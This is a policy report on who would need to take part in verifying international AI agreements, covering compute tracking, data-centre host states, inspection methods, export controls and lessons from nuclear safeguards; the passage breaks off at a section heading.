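# Who must take part in an international regime for verifying AI agreements and testing AI models together

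## What has to be checked, and how that decides who is needed

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states make promises to each other about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build and use AI systems. Verification means finding out whether the other side keeps its promises. The promises might concern the size of a training run (the long computation that produces a model), the results of a safety test, or the number of chips in a country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the Board's view and not the UN's, adds that the checking must not expose the developer's secrets.

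No verified agreement on advanced AI exists. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are still at the stage of talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. The two governments have no agreed way to check whether the other is keeping any of these commitments.

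### Why rivals want verification

Two rivals may race even if both would prefer that neither did, because each does worst if it holds back alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that reliable detection of cheating could make states willing to accept agreements they would otherwise refuse. They cite as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible. In AI, a state that takes precautions alone may weaken its own industry and still face the hazards of everyone else's systems, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

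When verification falls short, negotiators tend to leave out whatever they cannot check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so a complete ban required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures produced by seismologists. An AI agreement would need the same kind of judgment.

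Verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists, as Daley points out. A country that expects a small lead in AI to turn into lasting dominance has little reason to give its rival warning, however good the verification tools are.

### What a state can learn from outside

Some agreements can be verified without the other side's help. Harack and colleagues give the example of the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no cooperative checks because nobody thought a great power could hide a naval build-up. States can still monitor anything large and visible with satellites, intelligence and similar means, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means.

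An analyst with satellite images can identify a large data centre's halls, cooling plant and power supply, and estimate roughly how many AI chips (processors built for training or running AI models) the site could hold. But the halls look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Spies and hackers sometimes learn more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could provide reliable, continuous knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres. Getting that knowledge requires cooperation from the side being checked.

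In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by whose help each needs. They class five as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need the consent of the state under suspicion, because inspectors have to enter its data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, need the hardware makers' help.

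The sorting slightly overstates how much a state can check from outside without help. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements. They note that power monitoring depends on the cooperation of electricity companies and that aircraft need permission to fly over. Of the physical methods they examine closely, satellites are the only one a state can use entirely on its own.

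### Why the checks centre on compute

Developers make AI models out of data, algorithms and compute, meaning computing capacity and the calculations done with it. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy and store in almost no space. Compute requires chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for basing verification on compute. First, advanced AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large installations can be detected. Third, states can withhold chips from a buyer, but can hardly withhold an algorithm that has leaked. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, few actors control it, with TSMC of Taiwan alone manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity instead but decided against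 it, because electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to pry into far more than AI.

Compute, however, is only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what worries governments, and the link between the two changes as algorithms improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. Their draft therefore restricts some research as well as chips. Harack and colleagues flag consumer hardware as another gap, because the best graphics cards are nearly as powerful as AI chips.

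### An example agreement

Daley describes a deliberately demanding case, which will serve as the example from here on. The United States and China agree to forbid any training run above a set size on covered chips unless its operator has declared it in advance and monitors can follow it. The agreement doesn't cap the size of runs, so both countries may keep building ever larger models, but each gets warning of the other's large runs.

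Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of the agreement, would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Daley picked two countries to keep the argument simple and says that a real regime would also depend on the other states that host relevant chips and cloud services.

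The literature borrows two terms from computer security for the roles in such a deal. The Prover shows that it is complying, and the Verifier checks. In Daley's case, each country plays both roles.

### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues worked out what a Verifier has to establish before it can conclude that a Prover is complying. They start from a declaration, in which organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute (thousands of high-end chips running for months) report in confidence what they have and what they do with it. A Prover can then break the rules in four ways, each of which the Verifier has to check for: it can declare something false, honestly declare something forbidden, run undeclared work in a data centre the Verifier knows about, or run undeclared work in one the Verifier doesn't know about.

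Confirming origin, which Baker and colleagues label 1.A, means establishing that declared models and outputs were produced as the Prover claims. If a company reports that its chips spent a month answering customers' questions, the Verifier needs evidence that they did so and that none of the month went to training. The task covers training, everyday use of models, and computing unrelated to AI. The evidence has to come from inside the data centre, and it carries more weight if someone besides the developer also holds it. Writing from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that well-designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that the developer need not be the only one to hold them.

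Confirming properties (1.B) means checking whether the model, data or code meets the rule, assuming the declaration is accurate. For example, a Verifier might check whether the model stayed below the agreed danger level on a test of weapons knowledge, or whether the training data left out prohibited biological sequences. The difficulty is partly scientific. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification mechanisms describes evaluating frontier models as currently a difficult problem, so even a Verifier with perfect access could still get a weak answer.

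Accounting for known sites (2.A) means showing that the declared work covers everything the chips in declared data centres did, with no large block of time left over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes one way to do this. The Verifier records timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The Prover must later show, on request, that its declared workloads match the fingerprints. The method also yields evidence on origin.

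To rule out hidden sites (2.B), the Verifier has to satisfy itself that no large undeclared cluster exists, whether in an unknown building, in an unreported part of a known one, or spread over many places. The fingerprinting paper sets this task aside completely, and no instrument inside a declared data centre can do it.

Baker and colleagues designed the scheme so that if all four claims hold, it follows logically that large-scale cheating has not happened. A regime is therefore about as strong as its weakest task, since a rational cheat will pick the one where detection is least likely. They allow one exception, which is that small violations in several places could add up to a large one. This is a reason to set the limits for each task with some margin.

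Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the weak point in verification and that this weakness will grow. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably find sites larger than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision). That threshold comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the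 United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is central to Daley's argument.

Who must take part depends first of all on what the agreement says, because not every agreement needs all four tasks. Daley's agreement needs checks on origin, known sites and hidden sites, because a country could break it by passing off a large run as something else or by carrying it out in secret. It has little need to check the properties of models, since it sets no standard that a model must meet. If it also required a safety test before release, it would need a body able to run that test.

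The state of the tools also matters. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the approaches into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and find that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### When a participant is indispensable

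A participant (a state, company or institute) is indispensable if some required claim cannot be checked without it and nothing can replace it. A firm that sells satellite pictures may be very useful, but another firm's pictures could replace them. Only Malaysia can give permission to enter a building there, but it is indispensable only if the country could house enough chips to matter.

When a participant stays away, confidence in a claim usually falls by degrees, so "uncheckable" has to be defined by a threshold. A claim is uncheckable when the remaining evidence cannot give the Verifier the level of confidence that the Parties (the states bound by the agreement) require. If they require less confidence, some indispensable participants become merely helpful. The dispute over three inspections or seven was about how much confidence to require.

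There are at least five ways to take part in an agreement. A state can sign it, and so take on the obligations. It can admit inspectors. A state or company can supply hardware, such as chips and monitoring devices, or the records of who bought it. Someone also has to carry out the inspections, and someone has to test the models. A state can fill some of these roles without filling the others. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Washington and Moscow combined three roles in their bilateral nuclear treaties, since each signed, opened its own sites and sent its own inspectors.

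Putting the four tasks together with Wasil and colleagues' question about whose help each method needs gives a first list of candidates.

| Task | Who has to cooperate | What a Verifier has without them |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of declared models and outputs (1.A) | Developers and data-centre operators, with records; the host state, with access; suppliers of monitoring hardware that both sides trust | Company statements, leaks, intelligence |
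| Properties of declared models, data and code (1.B) | Developers, with access to the model; a testing body whose results both sides accept | Tests of public products, which miss unreleased models |
| Full account of known sites (2.A) | Operators; the host state; inspectors; suppliers of monitoring hardware | Rough estimates from power and cooling |
| No hidden sites (2.B) | Any state where a large stock of chips could stand; chip makers, with production and sales records | Satellites and intelligence, good mainly for large sites |

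A host state is the state where a data centre is located, regardless of who owns or uses the data centre. Host states appear in three of the four rows, and their number in the last row is not fixed. How many of them matter depends on how many chips it takes to break the rule.

### How long uninspected chips would need

The time a group of chips takes to complete a training run is

T = C / (N × p × u)

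where C is the size of the run in FLOP (single floating-point operations, the unit in which developers count training), N is the number of chips, p is the speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed which the chips achieve in practice. Real training keeps chips waiting for data and for each other, so u is well below one.

Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, 16 chips perform 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations a second. They would need 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's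 speed. On either set of assumptions, an owner with only 16 chips is unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, so a regime with this threshold can leave such owners alone.

The same formula, solved for N, gives the number of chips needed to finish a run in a chosen time. The table shows this number for a 90-day run, again at 40% utilisation, alongside what Koopmanschap and Barten found about detecting a single site of that size from outside.

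| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 325 | Very hard |
| 10^25 | about 3,250 | Hard |
| 10^26 | about 32,500 | Likely, but concealment is possible |
| 10^27 | about 325,000 | Very likely |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training above a set size, with one limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The choice of limit changes who has to take part. At 10^27, satellites and intelligence would cover most of the search for hidden sites, and only countries able to house and power hundreds of thousands of chips would need to be included. A few hundred chips in any of dozens of countries would be enough to break a limit of 10^24, and the Verifier would need domestic authorities and chip makers' sales records to find them.

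These figures are rough. The formula leaves out memory, the links between chips, and runs spread over several sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical with little loss of efficiency. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the ability that took 16 chips five years to produce will take them 20 months after one year of progress and less than seven months after two. Parties that want to keep monitoring the same abilities will therefore have to lower the threshold, and each reduction will bring more host states under it.

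## States that host data centres

Inspectors who enter a data centre exercise public authority on the host state's territory, and only that state can allow it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that one state may not exercise its power on the territory of another unless a rule of international law permits it. If the United States and China signed the agreement that Daley describes, each could open its own data centres to the other's inspectors, but neither could open one in Malaysia, even if an American company had built it and filled it with American chips.

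The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave Soviet inspectors the right to visit American missile bases, some of which were in Western Europe. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore signed a separate agreement with the United States to admit the inspectors, without joining the treaty. States that host data centres could likewise agree to admit AI inspectors without joining the AI agreement itself.

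### What the owner's state, the operator and the customer can add

A government has power over companies headquartered in its country, but that power does not extend to letting inspectors into their buildings abroad. A country's role in the AI supply chain through its companies can differ widely from its role through activity on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain and activity on Swiss territory to one. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and activity on Vietnamese territory to four. They add that neither having the companies nor hosting the activity is enough by itself to give a government control.

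The owner's state can still contribute a good deal. The United States can order an American company to produce records that it stores abroad, as the CLOUD Act of 2018 already allows in criminal investigations. It can also decide who gets American chips, based on a company's nationality as well as its location. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even when its site is in a third country. But an owner's government could also forbid its companies to show inspectors anything.

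The cloud operator knows which chips it has installed, when they were busy and which customer was paying, but it often does not know what the customer was computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of them remotely. A customer in one country may therefore run code on chips located in a second country and owned by a company from a third. If the customer withholds its code and data, inspectors can still count chips and hours, but they have much weaker evidence of whether the work was training.

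### A campus in Abu Dhabi

All of these parties are present in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, under a technology framework between the two governments. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), reports that the UAE's national security adviser controls G42 and that the American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United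 States.

If China wanted assurance that no American company was carrying out an undeclared training run in the United Arab Emirates, it would need the cooperation of both the American and Emirati governments. Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to open their records and could make further chip exports conditional on inspection, but only the Emirati government could admit the inspectors. Because it has promised Washington to distance itself from Chinese AI, the Emirati government would probably want American approval before letting Chinese officials in.

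The site may also become harder to observe from outside. After Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, officials began revising the plan. Reuters' sources expect a network of sites across the country to replace most of the single 26-square-kilometre campus, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, including military data, possibly inside mountains. G42 says that work is proceeding as planned. If the sources are right, a Verifier could rely less on satellites and would depend more on Emirati cooperation, even though nobody involved was trying to evade an AI agreement.

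### Where the compute stands

The newest estimates, which Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, put 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI used customs records and added the chips that China makes for itself. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, that this method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable component. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

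An older method, which adds up known clusters, gives a similar picture. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of such clusters and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because information on the country's computing infrastructure is so limited. Smuggling can also distort customs records, because smuggled chips can appear under the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

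That leaves roughly 18% of the compute for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining countries would have around 3 million. That is enough for about nine 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP at once, or more than nine thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP. These figures are only a rough guide, since the two sources cover somewhat different periods.

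Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located. Matching chips to addresses is harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. That is well above the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but more than half of the compute still has no public address.

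Which states rank next after the United States and China as hosts of data centres depends on how much of their announced capacity gets built. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale plans in the UAE (5 gigawatts), India (5), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5). These total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 it projects for all of Europe in 2031. It also projects smaller sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, and says that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe may be more likely to fall through.

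*O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes both American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in enormous data centres in Malaysia. Under a US–China agreement, each side would want to know what the other's companies were doing there, and would need the Malaysian government's help to find out properly. Malaysia's records may also have gaps. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling.

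### An inspection, step by step

No inspectorate for AI data centres exists, so this section is a proposal based on the literature and on arms control practice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections could start immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of development. In their basic version, international inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras.

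The operator first declares the building's address and floor plan, the type and serial number of each chip, the power supply and the main uses. The declaration gives inspectors specific claims to check and makes a false entry itself a violation. It does not prove that the claims are true, and inspectors cannot use it to find undeclared sites.

Inspectors then compare the serial numbers with the chips in the racks. They do not have to look at all 20,000. If m of N declared chips are missing and the inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is roughly

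P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 325 chips. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 325 of the 20,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 180. If the agreement's limit were high enough that only a loss of 2,000 chips mattered, 30 checks would be enough. The count shows that the declared chips are present on the day of the visit, but not how they have been used or whether there are other chips elsewhere. Inspectors can look for undeclared chips by comparing the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records.

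Seals and cameras help show whether an inspection's findings still hold after the inspectors leave. A seal on a rack or storeroom shows whether somebody has opened it, and a camera records who came and what they carried. Scher and Thiergart say the main purpose is to ensure that declared chips do not leave their data centre. Neither device gives any information about the computation, and a camera records only what is in its view.

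Inspectors can monitor what enters and leaves a data centre by watching the loading bay, where servers arrive and depart. American inspectors kept a similar watch for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors can also watch the data cables. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside, which can send text answers to customers but cannot carry the constant exchange of data needed to train across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. A training run small enough to fit inside one group would escape the bandwidth limit. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in about 230 days and 10^25 in more than six years, so groups of this size suit a training limit of 10^25 FLOP much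 better than one of 10^24.

Electricity readings are an easy way to cross-check an operator's declarations. If the operator declared that half the site was idle but the site drew nearly full power, something is wrong. The readings are much less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart think a Verifier would struggle to classify chip activity from power use alone when a state is actively trying to deceive it, although temporary access to the code could make the method feasible.

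The operator can use these measurements to account for its chip-hours. The example site has 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 98% of its chips' time before a Verifier could rule out such a run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million chip-hours, more than the site can supply in 90 days.

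Inspectors return to check the seals, collect the recordings and repeat the count. How often they should return depends on how quickly the site could break the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same reasoning to nuclear material. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it could be used in a bomb, within about a year. The example site could reach 10^26 FLOP in just under five months, so a visit every two or three months would leave some margin. It could reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, so return visits would be far too slow for a limit that low, and the regime would need continuous monitoring.

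A challenge inspection takes inspectors at short notice to a suspected site, which may be undeclared. Inspectors can establish whether the site holds a large number of chips when they arrive. But they need a lead from satellites, sales records or an informant, and finding nothing at one site is little evidence that others are empty. The host state has to accept such visits in advance, because a government that can decide case by case will refuse when an inspection matters most. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse another state publicly, or to invite a challenge in return.

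### How the agreement's limit decides which hosts are needed

A country with 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody inspects could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

The table extends the comparison to other limits. Its power figures assume that an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the true figures are lower and falling.

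| Limit (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 uninspected H100-equivalents | Power needed for a 90-day run | Hosts that could matter individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | about 0.5 megawatts | Almost any country with a commercial data centre |
| 10^25 | 29 days | about 5 megawatts | Most countries with a cloud industry |
| 10^26 | 290 days | about 45 megawatts | Countries with large AI sites, such as Malaysia, Japan and several in Europe |
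| 10^27 | 8 years | about 450 megawatts | The UAE, and others if their gigawatt plans go ahead |

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is one of the stricter proposals. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, and a university department can own that many, so practically every country would count as a host state. The treaty therefore aims for worldwide participation. The cluster rule would not be enough to enforce the 10^22 threshold, because a cluster of 16 chips is exempt and can reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A Verifier would need another way to find unapproved runs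 just above that size.

American export law sets a threshold between these extremes. A rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across connected data centres. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would need 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule shows that one government considers it practicable to ask overseas data centres about customers of this size, although it is unrelated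 to any international agreement.

Judging hosts one at a time becomes misleading once developers can spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips will then be able to work together on a large run, and they conclude that even relatively small data centres may need monitoring. Twenty such groups in ten countries would have 100,000 H100-equivalents in total. Ignoring the time lost in communication, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, while a single group would need more than a year and a half. The Verifier could manage if any one of the ten countries stayed out, but not if all of them did.

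A better test is therefore the total number of uninspected chips that one developer could bring together. If the Parties want a secret run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year, that total has to stay below about 8,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. They can keep it below that limit by persuading more hosts to accept inspection or by sending fewer chips to hosts that refuse. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial, because they concentrate compute in a few countries.

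Improving algorithms and a growing stock of chips are both lengthening the list of indispensable host states. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, work that takes 10,000 chips 290 days today will take them 97 days next year and 32 the year after. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A list drawn up when an agreement was signed would need revising within a year or two.

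### Why a host might refuse

Some governments will object to foreign inspectors on principle, especially if the inspectors are enforcing an agreement the host did not help make. A state that hosts both American and Chinese companies will also worry that helping to check one side's data centres may look like siding with the other.

Operators promise their customers confidentiality, and a customer's model may be worth billions of dollars. A host country that let inspectors near it could lose business to one that did not. Delays would also be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its value, and finds that speed matters more to investors than energy prices or tax incentives. It ranks the United States and the UAE as the most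 competitive locations. Making operators wait for an inspector before they could open would remove much of the UAE's appeal, so inspectors would do better to take their inventory during construction.

Military use is harder to accommodate. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first phase in Abu Dhabi will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Inspectors could end up working near machines that handle the host's own defence files. Managed access, with screens and agreed routes, would help if the sensitive work were done in separate rooms, but much less if it ran on the same chips as commercial customers' work.

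The war with Iran has added physical danger to these reasons. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named the Abu Dhabi project as a potential target and included a map. Reuters later confirmed the project's location, which had not been public, near an air base that hosts American troops. A government in that position may be reluctant to give an international body the coordinates, floor plans and power connections of its data centres, since a leak would give an attacker a list of targets. The technical secretariat would have to protect the declared information roughly as carefully as the host does.

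### What could persuade it

Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding participants with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions and visa bans where rewards fail. Access to chips is probably the strongest inducement, because data centres soon become outdated without new ones. The UAE, for example, agreed to cut AI ties with China to get chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, uses this lever more forcefully. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting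 requirements, and the rule's effective date is 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Host states have taken the pressure seriously. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end South-east Asia's data centre boom. Singapore's government replied that it values its international reputation and does not condone companies that use their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A few days before the rule appeared, Malaysia announced that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to 박. Such a law could give an inspectorate a domestic partner with powers of entry and access to electricity and customs records.

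Still, one state set these conditions for its own purposes. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule concerns who the customer is. It doesn't limit the size of training runs or provide for international inspections. An agreement that included China would have to replace the condition that keeps out Chinese customers with one that requires hosts to admit inspectors. Washington might not want to make that change, and a host that had already lost its Chinese customers would have less reason to admit Chinese inspectors.

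Conditions on supply also work better before chips are delivered than after. A host that already has 100,000 chips can expel inspectors and keep the chips. It would lose access to spare parts and the next generation of chips. That would be a serious loss while the industry grows at its present rate, but a government planning a single forbidden training run might accept it.

### How nuclear safeguards obtain consent

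The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and install seals and cameras. The government consents once, in a treaty, and routine visits then need no new political decision.

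For two decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had been inspecting other buildings. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it declares more of its nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought one into force, but by 2025 Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which both plan gigawatt-scale AI data centres, had not. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also have to account for known sites and find hidden ones, so it would be wise to obtain states' consent to both at the start.

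Brazil also had industrial secrets to protect. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from inspectors behind panels. The two sides agreed that inspectors could follow the uranium through the plant without seeing the machines in full. Data-centre inspectors could likewise measure what goes in and comes out while the operator keeps its software private, although data is harder to account for than uranium.

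Nuclear suppliers have made inspection a condition of trade. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has generally refused to supply reactors and fuel to states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states unless they accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The UAE went further in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and agreed to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American nuclear exports began. Because the UAE has already accepted international inspection in return for American technology, a similar bargain over chips is more plausible there than in most places. Suppliers can waive their conditions, however, as the group did in 2008 for India, which had nuclear weapons and kept its military facilities outside safeguards.

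The IAEA has an equivalent of the 16-chip threshold. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The original protocol also left the agency with little means of checking that the quantities were small, and the IAEA tightened the terms in 2005. An AI agreement that exempted countries with few chips would need to include some continuing right to check how many they have.

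The nuclear model fits AI badly in two respects. First, processing nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse months later, whereas a chip that has finished a training run looks like any other chip. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as having them, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civil facilities they choose to offer. An AI agreement would have to begin with those two countries, which have most of the compute, and neither has ever accepted the kind of nuclear inspection that Japan or Germany has.

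A host state can also withdraw its consent to inspections. North Korea refused the IAEA access to two suspect sites in 1993 and then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021. Both refusals were warnings, and other governments had time to respond because building a bomb takes many further steps. AI might allow much less time. The first 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi could power about 140,000 H100-equivalents. If a host with that many chips expelled the inspectors, the operator could reach 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

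## States and companies that make the chips

Even if every host state opened its declared data centres, inspectors could not rule out undeclared ones. Random sampling works inside a building, but inspectors cannot sample from sites that are not on any list.

A regime can also check for hidden sites by counting chips, because they come from a small number of factories. Subtracting the number of chips inspectors have found from the number the factories have made gives the most that all hidden sites together could contain.

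### Why track chips rather than search for data centres

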